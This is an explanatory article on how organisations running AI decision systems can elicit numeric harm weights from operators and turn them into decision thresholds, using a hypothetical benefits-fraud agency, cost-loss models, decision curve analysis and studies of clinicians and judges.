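# Eliciting numeric weights on harms from the people who run AI systems

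## What is a harm weight, and who has to supply one?

A harm weight is a number for how bad one harm is relative to another, on a scale where twice the number means twice as bad. Organisations need these numbers once they let an AI system flag, block, rank or release things such as benefit claims, posts, patients' scans or answers to users. The system acts on predictions, some of which are wrong, and different errors harm different people in different ways, so the right settings depend on how those harms compare. That comparison has to come from the operator, the person or body that manages the decisions an AI system makes or guides and answers for its settings. Elicitation means using a structured procedure to obtain the operator's comparison as a number.

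### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 housing benefit claims every month, 500 of them fraudulent. A model gives each claim a predicted probability of fraud, between 0 and 1. The software then pays the claim, sends it to a caseworker for manual review, or suspends it. Each of these actions can do harm. Suspension can leave an honest claimant unable to pay the rent, payment can give money to a fraudster, and review delays money for people who mostly did nothing wrong.

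If we ignore review for now, the system either suspends a claimant or pays the claim. A false alarm (also "false positive") occurs when the system predicts fraud and suspends an honest claimant. A miss ("false negative") occurs when it pays a fraudulent claim. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the two kinds of error and the two kinds of correct decision. Here are the agency's counts for one month under two possible settings.

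| | Suspend above 50% | Suspend above 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims suspended | 320 | 220 |
| Honest claims suspended (false alarms) | 100 | 20 |
| Fraudulent claims paid (misses) | 180 | 280 |
| Honest claims paid | 9,400 | 9,480 |
| All errors | 280 | 300 |

Moving the cut-off from 50% to 71% spares 80 honest claimants a suspension and lets 100 more frauds through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. Suppose the head of the agency holds that one wrongful suspension is as bad as 2.5 undetected frauds. Measured in undetected frauds, the errors come to 430 at the 50% cut-off (100 × 2.5 + 180) and 330 at the 71% cut-off (20 × 2.5 + 280), so the higher cut-off is better. If she thought the two errors equally bad, the lower cut-off would be better, with 280 errors against 300. Her weight of 2.5 puts the decision threshold, the probability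 above which the system acts, at 71%, by a formula that the next section derives.

She also has to give the delay a weight. If she judges ten delays to be as bad as one undetected fraud, the agency's three weights are 2.5 for a wrongful suspension, 1 for an undetected fraud and 0.1 for a delay. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats human review in much the same way, as a third action with its own cost, and adds the cost of reviewers' mistakes.

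### How likely, how bad, how many

A harm weight describes only how bad a harm is, not how likely it is or how many cases it affects. People who discuss a system's errors tend to mix up the three.

Likelihood comes from the model and can be checked against data. If the model gives each of 1,000 claims a 30% probability of fraud, about 300 should turn out to be fraudulent. Statisticians call this agreement between probabilities and outcomes calibration. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data from 894 women, they found 23% more malignant tumours than the model had predicted in total. They reduced this error by refitting the probabilities to the outcomes. Asking surgeons how bad a missed cancer is would not have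 revealed or corrected it.

Even a good forecast does not determine what to do. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the manual for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes predicting the chance of rain from deciding whether to take an umbrella. In an exercise from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), the researchers give a language model a decision problem without stating how bad each of the two errors would be. The model must judge whether anyone could make the decision from the remaining information and, if not, name what is missing.

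Severity and likelihood can rank harms in opposite orders. Google's *Safety settings* guide, for developers who build on its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". A filter might give the first sentence a higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe. The guide's adjustable filters block content by probability alone. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* page describes separate scores for the probability that content is harmful and for how severe the harm is. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. That definition may suit a law, but "risk" is a poor word to use in an interview question, because an official who rates wrongful suspensions as "high risk" may mean that they are frequent or that they are severe.

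The weight should also leave out the number of cases, because the total harm is already the number of errors times the weight of each. An operator who gives fraud a low weight because only one claim in twenty is fraudulent, or a high one because the monthly total is large, counts the cases twice. Van Calster and colleagues warn against this confusion of how rare an event is with how bad the errors are. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook give a hypothetical example in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021). A doctor deciding which patients should get chemotherapy holds that an untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The cancer affects 26% of the women and 22% of the men, but the best rule for both groups is to treat anyone whose probability of cancer exceeds 20%, because the threshold doesn't depend on the base rate or the spread of risk within a group.

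Dividing false alarms by misses in a confusion matrix does not give the harm weight, because that ratio also depends on how common the disease is. At the 10% cut-off that clinicians commonly recommend, ADNEX produced 164 false alarms and 20 misses, or 8.2 false alarms per miss. That cut-off corresponds to a weight of 9. The two figures are close by luck. In a hospital where malignant tumours were rarer, the same model at the same cut-off would produce many more false alarms per miss, but a missed cancer would be no worse, so the weight would still be 9.

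All this assumes that harms add up case by case, which they sometimes don't. If the agency has only enough caseworkers for 300 reviews a month, sending one claim to review pushes another out, so the decisions are not independent.

### Why a ranking will not do

The head of the agency might prefer to say only that a wrongful suspension is worse than an undetected fraud. That ranking is compatible with a wrongful suspension being 1.1, 2.5 or 50 times as bad. The corresponding thresholds for suspension are about 52%, 71% and 98%. A claimant with a predicted probability of 80% keeps her money under the 98% threshold and loses it under the other two.

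The ovarian model provides an example of this among real experts. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of acceptable thresholds from 5% to 40%. Every threshold in that range implies that a missed cancer is worse than needless advanced surgery, so the clinicians agree on the ranking. But a 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer properly treated, while a 40% threshold means accepting 1.5. If a woman's estimated probability of cancer is 20%, the lower threshold calls for advanced surgery and the higher one for conservative surgery. Technical papers often give only a ranking too. In its general set-up, the paper on human review mentioned above treats a miss as "far" worse than a false alarm, which is not precise enough to compute a threshold.

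Labels such as "high", "medium" and "low" fail for a related reason. They don't specify how many medium harms are as bad as one high one. The number could be two, or it could be over two hundred. Software can still offer such labels as settings. In the Gemini guide, a firm chooses for each category of content whether to block at a high probability, at medium and above, or at low and above. These settings work because someone at Google has tied the labels to the model's scores. But the firm can't use them to express that wrongly blocking a user's harmless question is, say, a fifth as bad as letting a hateful answer through. The firm picks a level that seems about right, and that choice implies some weight or range of weights.

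A ratio avoids this problem. Nobody has to put a price in euros on a missed rent payment, because doubling every weight changes no decision. Only the proportions matter. Bakalar and colleagues explain that a ratio of four means one would trade four false alarms for one miss, and vice versa. The number depends on which harm is the numerator. If one wrongful suspension is as bad as 2.5 undetected frauds, then one undetected fraud is 0.4 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. By convention, the cost ratio *k* is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm, so the agency's *k* is 0.4.

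### The weight that comes with the default

An operator who finds the question distasteful cannot avoid it by asking the technical staff for the most accurate system. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, so it counts every error equally. At the invented agency, the 50% cut-off has the higher accuracy, at 97.2% against 97.0%. Choosing it for that reason treats leaving an honest family without rent money as exactly as bad as making one fraudulent payment, which nobody at the agency believes.

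This holds for accuracy in general, not just in the example. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) define the regret of a classifier as its expected cost compared with perfect prediction, where a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*. They then show that accuracy equals one minus twice the regret at *c* = ½, where both errors cost the same. In criminal sentencing, they note, maximising accuracy equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Writing about performance metrics more broadly in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* (2022), Lovell, Capra and colleagues observe that evaluators typically ignore the costs of decisions by using metrics that "implicitly treat the costs of false positives and negatives as equal". They consider these costs subjective and hard to elicit. They propose that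 anyone who reports such a metric should at least state that the evaluation treats false alarms and missed detections as equally costly.

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* argued in 2000 that accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they rarely are. Flores and colleagues had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024, and accuracy was still the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, ICML and FAccT, with a share above 50%. Because a model did the reading, the exact share may be off. Ordinary software also uses this equal weighting. By default, scikit-learn predicts "yes" when the probability exceeds 0.5, which is the best rule only if the two errors are equally bad, and according to its manual this cut-off is not ideal for most uses.

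Changing the metric without thinking about weights can make things worse. The scikit-learn tool for tuning a threshold maximises "balanced accuracy" by default, though the manual advises picking a metric that suits the use. Here, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of frauds that the system catches and the share of honest claimants that it leaves alone. With 500 frauds and 9,500 honest claims, one missed fraud lowers the first share by 1/500, while one wrongful suspension lowers the second by 1/9,500. A missed fraud therefore counts 19 times as much as a wrongful suspension, which the name "balanced" doesn't indicate. The best threshold on this metric is a 5% probability of fraud, the same as the overall fraud rate, so the agency would suspend people who are very probably honest. The agency's head wanted a wrongful suspension to count 2.5 times as much as a missed fraud.

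### Who the operators are

The operators here are people like the head of a benefits agency, the clinical lead of a hospital department that uses a diagnostic model, the manager of a bank's fraud team or a platform's moderation team, and the firm that offers a language model to its customers. The EU's AI Act has a near equivalent, the "deployer", which is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. Its own term "operator" is much wider and covers providers, importers and distributors as well as deployers.

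Developers know the most about how often a system errs, but that knowledge does not tell them how bad each error is. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which deals with a model for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, gives wrongly keeping a kidney in the regular allocation sequence a weight of 1 and leaves open the weight for wrongly taking one out. It reports results for seven values of that second weight, from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91% down to 10%. This sensibly leaves the choice to whoever runs the allocation. Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook similarly hold that those responsible for the product and its policies should decide whose harms the system puts first, and that the technical work is to check that the system makes the chosen trade-off. They add that for many systems in use, nobody made such a decision, and the trade-offs came from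 rules of thumb, inertia and possibly mistakes.

In practice, Google fixes some of the weights for Gemini and sets defaults for the rest. Firms can adjust the filters for harassment or dangerous content, and these filters are off by default for recent models. But Google always blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children, and customers cannot change that.

People affected by a system's errors know things that its operators don't, especially what a harm is like to live through. Lovell and colleagues suggest imagining how differently a clinician and a patient would weigh the errors of the same diagnostic system. In cancer treatment, both kinds of error at least fall on the same patient. With a spam filter, as Bakalar and colleagues point out, false alarms fall mainly on people who publish and misses on people who read, and each group would choose a very different filter.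 Benefit fraud is similar, because claimants suffer the wrongful suspensions, taxpayers pay for the fraud, and neither group can change the threshold. A later section covers what to do when operators and these groups disagree.

The operator is the person to ask because she has the authority to change the setting and has to answer for it, but that doesn't make her a neutral judge. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, asks of any AI tool, among other things, who suffers when it is wrong and who is accountable when it fails. At the agency, those are different people. A wrongful suspension that reaches the newspapers may hurt the agency's head more than fifty that don't, though each one leaves a claimant without rent money whether or not it is reported.

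## How does a cost-loss model turn weights into a decision rule?

The cost-loss model helps people decide whether to guard against something that may not happen. It uses two amounts of harm to calculate the probability above which acting does less harm on average than not acting. The model began with weather forecasts, where the arithmetic is easiest to follow.

### Frost and heaters

Suppose a fruit grower can heat her orchard on cold nights. Heating costs €1,000 a night and prevents a frost from destroying €10,000 worth of fruit. If the probability of frost is *p*, she loses an average of *p* × €10,000 by not heating. Heating is cheaper on average when *p* × €10,000 is more than €1,000, which means when the chance of frost is above 10%.

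In general, if protection costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*, protecting is better when *C* < *pL*, or when *p* is greater than the cost-loss ratio, *C/L*. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that this rule gives the best results over a long run of decisions. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), still gives users the same advice. According to ECMWF, Allan Murphy devised methods for measuring how much probability forecasts are worth to their users.

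The forecaster supplies the probability and each user supplies a cost-loss ratio, so the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about orchards. If the chance of frost is 30%, this grower should heat, while a neighbour with hardier trees and a ratio of 40% should not. A forecast of only "frost" or "no frost" gives them no basis for acting differently. Carter assumes that such forecasts name the more likely outcome, which suits a user whose ratio is one half. Using 24-hour rain forecasts for Boston from the summer of 1967, Carter found that, at most ratios, users without perfect forecasts would have had the lowest expenses if they compared the probability with their own ratio.

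*L* covers only the loss that protection prevents. If the heaters save half the fruit, *L* is €5,000 and the threshold rises to 20%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give a medical example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A drug lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth, but 1% of the people who take it get a side effect as bad as a heart attack. The benefit equals the harm for someone with a 10% risk, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the two would be equal at a 5% risk.

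### From two costs to four

A system that makes yes-or-no decisions has four possible outcomes, and each can have a cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table of these four costs. Write FP for the cost of a false alarm, FN for a miss, TP for acting correctly and TN for correctly doing nothing. For a case with probability *p*,

- acting costs *p* × TP + (1 − *p*) × FP on average;
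- not acting costs *p* × FN + (1 − *p*) × TN on average.

Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the decision threshold:

threshold = (FP − TN) / [(FP − TN) + (FN − TP)]

Only two differences appear in this formula. FP − TN is the harm of a false alarm, or how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when the event wasn't coming. FN − TP is the harm of a miss, or how much worse it is to do nothing than to act when the event was coming. Dividing the top and bottom by the harm of a false alarm leaves 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the cost ratio. The four costs therefore reduce to one number, or one "degree of freedom", as Elkan puts it. Elkan also requires both differences to be positive. If a false alarm were no worse than correctly doing nothing, the best policy would be to act on everybody, whatever the model predicted.

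The grower's costs fit the same table.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Don't heat | €10,000 | €0 |

A false alarm costs her €1,000 more than doing nothing. A miss costs her €9,000 more than heating, because preventing the loss would have cost €1,000. So *k* = (*L* − *C*)/*C* = 9, not 10, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, as before.

*L/C* and *k* are easy to confuse in an interview. A grower who says that losing the crop is ten times as bad as paying for a night's heating has given *L/C*. Entering her 10 as *k* gives a threshold of 9.1%, close to the correct 10%. But if the loss is only twice the cost of protection, the correct threshold is 50% and the mistaken one is 33%. A safer question is how much worse an unheated frosty night is than a heated one. Doctors can make the same mistake. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer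 accepts nine unnecessary ones, so her *k* is 9.

Elkan found a related error in the cost table that came with a well-known set of German loan applications. The table put the cost of refusing a good customer at 1, the cost of lending to a bad one at 5, and the cost of either correct decision at 0. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied, so both refusals should have the same cost. Suppose the bank lends to one good customer and one bad one, and refuses one of each. It earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it is down 4. Four customers who all borrowed and repaid would leave it up 4. The true difference is 8, but the table makes it 6.

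This slip happens not to affect the threshold. With either set of costs, the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above one in six, because both sets give the same difference between lending and refusing for each kind of customer. But the slip makes the totals misleading when someone compares two years with different shares of bad customers. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from the position before the decision.

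### Three actions at the benefits agency

The head of the invented benefits agency gave weights of 2.5 to a wrongful suspension, 1 to an undetected fraud and 0.1 to a delay. Multiplying all three by four turns the first two into whole numbers, 10 and 4, and makes the delay 0.4. A review causes a delay and also takes up a caseworker's time. Suppose she gives the delay and the caseworker's time a combined weight of 1 on this scale.

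If a claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent, paying it does harm only if it is fraudulent, so the expected harm is 4*p*. Suspension does harm only if the claimant is honest, so its expected harm is 10(1 − *p*). A review does a harm of 1 either way, assuming caseworkers always reach the right answer.

| Probability of fraud | Pay | Review | Suspend | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 9 | Pay |
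| 25% | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | Pay or review |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1 | 4 | Review |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1 | 2 | Review |
| 90% | 3.6 | 1 | 1 | Review or suspend |
| 95% | 3.8 | 1 | 0.5 | Suspend |

Paying is better than review when 4*p* < 1, so the agency should pay below 25%. Suspension is better than review when 10(1 − *p*) < 1, so it should suspend above 90% and review everything in between. Without a review option, the agency compares 4*p* with 10(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 10/14, or 71.4%, and the formula 1/(1 + *k*) gives the same threshold with *k* = 4/10. A claimant at 80% would lose her money under the two-action rule, whereas a caseworker would look at her claim first under the three-action rule.

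The agency should never use a review if its harm is greater than 2.86. At a probability of 71.4%, paying and suspending each have an expected harm of 2.86, and at every other probability one of them has a lower expected harm.

Caseworkers also make mistakes. Suppose they approve 10% of the fraudulent claims they review and wrongly suspend 2% of the honest claimants. The expected harm of a review is then 1 + 0.1 × 4*p* + 0.02 × 10(1 − *p*), or 1.2 + 0.2*p*. The agency should now review claims with a fraud probability between about 32% and 86%, a narrower band than before.

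The same method works for any number of actions. The decision-maker computes the expected harm of each and chooses the action with the smallest. With more than two actions, one ratio is not enough, and somebody has to fill in a larger table. Carter used a table with 25 entries, on a scale from 0 to 1, for aircraft landing and taking off in five categories of cloud and visibility. Gerald Shreve, a professor of aeronautics, had drawn it up in consultation with private, business and commercial aircraft operators. Carter expected individual operators to need different values.

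### Running the formula backwards

A threshold also determines a weight, because a threshold *t* is the best one only if *k* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. Any system that applies a cut-off to a probability therefore has an implied weight, even if nobody chose it.

| Threshold | Implied harm of one miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.33 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 71.4% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

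Some medical researchers now state the conversion when they report results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, which describes a model that can send a sample to an expert, gives the same ratios as the table for cut-offs of 5% and 30%. In *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, the threshold is the probability at which a clinician is indifferent between the two actions.

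If a second agency reviews every claim with a 5% to 60% probability of fraud and suspends any claim above that range, its two thresholds give two ratios. The lower threshold implies that an undetected fraud is as bad as 20 reviews, since 1/20 is 5%. The upper threshold implies that a wrongful suspension is as bad as 2.5 reviews, since 1 − 1/2.5 is 60%. The agency is therefore acting as if an undetected fraud were eight times as bad as a wrongful suspension. Its managers might be surprised by this ratio and might reject it, because an implied weight is only the weight that would justify the thresholds.

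### Net benefit and decision curves

A good threshold doesn't guarantee that a model is worth using. Treating everybody, or nobody, might do less harm. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way of checking this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It needs only the data on which researchers test the model, plus a threshold. The quantity it computes is the net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − false alarms × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / number of cases

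The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) equals 1/*k*, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as true positives. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the exchange rate that a wine importer uses to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model from the previous section, a 10% threshold means that each false alarm counts as one ninth of a cancer properly treated. Among 894 women, the model correctly identified 414 cancers and produced 164 false alarms. Its score is 414 − 164/9, or about 396, which divided by 894 gives the net benefit of 0.44 that Van Calster and colleagues report. Giving all the women advanced surgery would have treated all 434 cancers but led to 460 unnecessary operations, for a score of 434 − 460/9, or about 383, and a net benefit of 0.43. Giving nobody advanced surgery scores zero. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, using the model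 is therefore equivalent to properly treating about 13 more cancers among the 894 women with no extra unnecessary surgery, which is a smaller gain than 0.44 alone might suggest.

Meteorologists use the same two baselines. Without a forecast, a grower either protects the crop every night or never does, whichever is cheaper. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, notes that a forecast has its highest relative value for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, because the two baselines then cost the same. The 10% threshold for ADNEX is far from that point, since 49% of the women had cancer, and operating on everyone was already a fairly good policy.

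A decision curve repeats the calculation for a range of thresholds and plots the results. Each threshold sets both the cut-off and the weight. Vickers and colleagues suggest reading the horizontal axis as preference, running from "I'm worried about disease" to "I'm worried about biopsy". A doctor treating a man with school-age children might be near the left end. In their hypothetical prostate cancer study, a model beats the alternatives except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where a biopsy for everyone is slightly better. They stop the curve at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. ADNEX comes out ahead over the whole range from 5% to 40% that clinicians had given. The clinicians had to be asked for that range, but they didn't have to settle on one weight.

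*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce, with a "profit" for each true positive and a "loss" for each false positive, and remarks that in most applications nobody can measure either. Net benefit needs only their ratio, which is a smaller demand. Vickers and colleagues also argue that dropping the method doesn't remove the difficulty. If a model gives a man a 40% risk of cancer and nobody knows whether 40% is high or low, nobody can use it to decide anything.

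Current guidance on medical AI takes their side. Van Calster and colleagues wrote theirs for STRATOS, an initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It calls four things essential in any report on a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome:

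- the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher probability than a random patient without it;
- a plot of calibration;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease.

In the longer preprint, Van Calster and colleagues argue that good ranking and good calibration do not by themselves justify using a model. They want doctors to choose the threshold on medical grounds, not by searching for the cut-off that maximises some statistical score. They say little about how to elicit the threshold from doctors, and mostly recommend consulting experts about a plausible range.

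### Probabilities that are off

Everything so far assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank the patients in the same order, so its AUROC wouldn't change, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4% and decline the biopsy. If only 80% of the claims that the agency's model puts at 90% are fraudulent, suspending one does an expected harm of 2, twice that of a review. Van Calster and colleagues warn that errors of this kind near the threshold can make using a model worse than treating everybody or nobody.

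The usual fix is to refit the probabilities to observed outcomes and keep the cut-off. The alternative is to leave the probabilities alone and search past cases for the cut-off with the lowest total harm at the chosen weights. When Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, counting a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off was 6% instead of 10%. A lower cut-off is expected when a model underestimates risk. Both fixes need reliable outcomes, which a benefits agency may lack because it seldom learns which of the claims it paid were fraudulent.

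Even calibrated probabilities can mislead if acting on them changes the outcome, because the rule needs the probability that the event will happen if nobody acts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues point to self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose doctors withhold a treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, and the patients then do badly because they weren't treated. The predictions look accurate, but the patients are worse off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that evaluations should measure the effect on treatment decisions and patients, as well as predictive accuracy. Where researchers can estimate how much each person would benefit from action, the operator can compare that benefit with the harm of acting. Vickers and colleagues mention a version of decision curve analysis for models that estimate this benefit.

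### Harms that don't add up

Multiplying a weight by a count treats every error as equally bad. But a claimant whom the agency wrongly suspends twice in a year may spend her savings the first time and lose her home the second. The agency can account for this by giving the second suspension its own weight. If the agency's head sets that weight at 30 instead of 10, a claimant with an earlier suspension should go to review up to a probability of 97%, not 90%.

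Decisions can also interact. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, discuss a model of heart disease risk that doctors use both to prescribe statins and to enrol patients in a lifestyle programme. Adding the two net benefits makes sense only if the treatments don't affect each other, or if the programme's benefit is measured as the extra benefit it gives on top of statins. The two net benefits are also in different units, so if the programme prevents half as many heart attacks and strokes as statins do, its net benefit should count for half as much in the sum. If treatments interact and nobody has measured the extra benefit, the operator has to weigh each combination of actions as a separate option.

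### Stakes that differ from case to case

When the possible loss varies from case to case, the threshold should vary too. Elkan's example is a bank that can approve or refuse a card payment of *x* dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank *x*, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of *x*. Refusing a legitimate payment costs it $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent more fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment above 15% and a $1,000 payment above 4%, so it should refuse some large payments that are almost certainly legitimate.

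Here a formula that includes the size of the case replaces the fixed weight, and the software has to estimate both the stakes and the probability for each case. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes methods for estimating both from data. An operator would then have to say how harm grows with the amount of money, which is harder than giving one ratio.

Stakes can also change without moving the two-action threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine one group of patients for whom treatment hardly matters, with a best threshold of 10%, and another for whom it is a matter of life and death, with a best threshold of 11%. Averaging a model's net benefit over the two groups with equal weight would be a mistake, because almost all the harm is in the second group. At the benefits agency, the scale of the harms also affects individual decisions, because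 the agency has the third option of reviewing a case. If both errors are twice as bad for some claimants, at 20 and 8, and a review still costs 1, the threshold without review stays at 71.4%, but the agency should now review those claimants at probabilities from 12.5% to 95%.

### Aversion to a very bad month

Minimising average harm treats a 1% chance of a hundred harms the same as one certain harm. But a user with limited capital could go bankrupt after an unlucky run of losses. Carter describes such a user, who protects more often than the cost-loss rule recommends, starting when the forecast probability is within a margin of error below *C/L*. This caution costs money in the long run. When Carter tested a version of it on cloud forecasts for Seattle, with several levels of protection, the expense rose from 10.3% to 11.2% of the losses that protection could have prevented.

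*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that standard performance measures overlook rare but catastrophic failures, and it proposes a measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. In its example, two models have the same accuracy and the same AUROC, but one gives a negative case an 80% probability of being positive and the other gives it 70%. The proposed measure can help an organisation choose between models, but the operator still has to say how cautious she wants to be.

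For an agency with thousands of separate claims, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so caution about individual claims has little benefit. The danger is many errors at once, such as when a faulty update suspends 1,000 honest people in a week. If the head of the agency considers that more than ten times as bad as 100 wrongful suspensions, she should put weights on monthly totals and choose the policy with the lowest average harm under those weights. She could also set a hard limit on suspensions per day.

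### Too few caseworkers

The three-action rule assumes that the agency can review every claim between 25% and 90%. Suppose 700 claims a month fall in that range, but there are only enough caseworkers to review 300. The agency should then rank the claims by how much harm a review would prevent and review the top 300. Without a review, the expected harm is 4*p* if the agency pays the claim and 10(1 − *p*) if it suspends it. A review prevents the smaller of these amounts, minus 1. That comes to 0.2 at a probability of 30%, 1.8 at 70%, and 0.5 at 85%. Reviews prevent the most harm near 71.4%, where paying and suspending have the same expected harm.

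The result is the same as raising the weight of a review until only 300 claims qualify, since each review now also takes a place that another claim needed. If a weight of 2 is enough, the agency reviews claims between 50% and 80%, pays those below and suspends those above. An outsider who used the formula to infer the weights from these limits would conclude that the agency considers an undetected fraud only twice as bad as a review. The agency's head still thinks it is four times as bad, but she is short of staff. A later section describes a real system with the same shortage.

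## How can operators be asked for the numbers directly?

So far the head of the invented benefits agency has given her weights on demand: 2.5 for a wrongful suspension, 1 for an undetected fraud and 0.1 for a delay. A real manager probably has no such numbers ready, so an interviewer has to find a question she can answer and convert the answer into a weight.

The first step is to agree on what one unit of each harm is. "A wrongful suspension" could mean a claimant who gets her money back after two days or one who loses her flat. Suppose the units are typical cases. A wrongly suspended claimant goes four weeks without housing benefit and then receives the arrears. An undetected fraud costs the agency €3,000 that it never recovers. A review delays an honest claimant's money by ten days. If the manager pictures an eviction during one question and a short gap in payments during the next, her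 answers will be inconsistent whatever the method.

### Asking for the ratio

The shortest question is "How many false alarms are as bad as one miss?", and the answer is the cost ratio *k*. At the agency, the false alarm is the worse error, so the answer would be a fraction. It is easier to reverse the question and ask, "How many undetected frauds would be as bad as one wrongful suspension?" If the operator hesitates, the interviewer can narrow the range by asking her to compare one wrongful suspension with different numbers of frauds. Suppose she says it is worse than one fraud but not worse than ten, and then that it is worse than two but not worse than three. Her indifference point is near 2.5, so *k* is about 1/2.5 = 0.4. Asked the same questions about delays and frauds, she says ten delays are as bad as one fraud.

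The main weakness is that the question gives her little basis for choosing a number. She can't see from it that an answer of 5 instead of 2.5 would raise the cut-off for suspension from 71% to 83%, so she may just give a round number.

Doctors can be asked a more familiar version of the question, because they often describe a treatment by how many patients must take it for one to benefit. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, surveyed 214 doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, about injections that prevent blood clots in hospital patients. The injections can cause bleeding, so not everyone should have them. The researchers asked doctors for the largest number of patients they would be willing to treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50, and the answers ranged from 1 to 1,000 after the researchers removed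 one of 2,000 and one of a million.

The conversion has to account for the drug preventing only 46% of clots. Treating 50 patients prevents one clot if 46% of each patient's risk equals 1/50, which makes the risk 4.3%. (Mittman and colleagues report 5.4%, but that doesn't follow from the formula they give.) One clot is as bad as 50 courses of injections. Giving a course to someone who would otherwise get a clot prevents 46% of that harm on average, which is equal to the harm of 23 courses. Subtracting the harm of the course itself leaves 22, so *k* is 22, not 50.

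### Asking for the threshold

The interviewer can also ask for the cut-off directly: "Suppose no caseworker is free to review a claim. How probable must fraud be before the software should suspend the payment?" If the manager says 70%, then *k* = (1 − 0.7)/0.7, or 0.43. A more concrete wording is "Here are 100 claims with the same model score. Seventy are fraudulent and thirty are honest, but you can't tell which. Would you pay all of them or suspend all of them?" The interviewer then changes the mix until the manager finds it hard to choose.

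Monahan and Silver put a question of this kind to judges in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003). American courts can briefly commit a person to a psychiatric hospital as a danger to others. Statistical tools estimate the risk of violence, and people in the field agreed that the cut-off was "a matter of policy rather than of science", but according to Monahan and Silver nobody had asked the policy makers to set it. They asked 26 judges to choose the cut-off from five risk classes in the MacArthur study, a large American study of violence among psychiatric patients. As a group, the judges chose the third class, in which the likelihood of a violent act was 26%.

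That threshold gives *k* = 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. As a group, the judges treated releasing someone who goes on to be violent as 2.8 times as bad as committing someone who would have harmed nobody. This figure is a lower limit because the judges could choose only among five classes. A judge who would commit people in the third class but not the second has a threshold somewhere between the two, and any threshold below 26% means a higher *k*. The judges' individual thresholds also varied greatly, so a person's liberty could depend on which judge heard the case.

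*How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* (Mossman and Hart, 1993) had earlier considered the same decision from the point of view of the people who suffer the errors. Its two pilot studies examined how people weigh three days in a psychiatric hospital against an attack by someone with a knife. Most preferred the hospital, but a substantial minority preferred the attack. Anyone in that minority has a *k* below 1 and should want commitment only when violence is more likely than not. Mossman and Hart concluded that the answers implicitly favoured strict rules, under which courts would release many potentially violent people.

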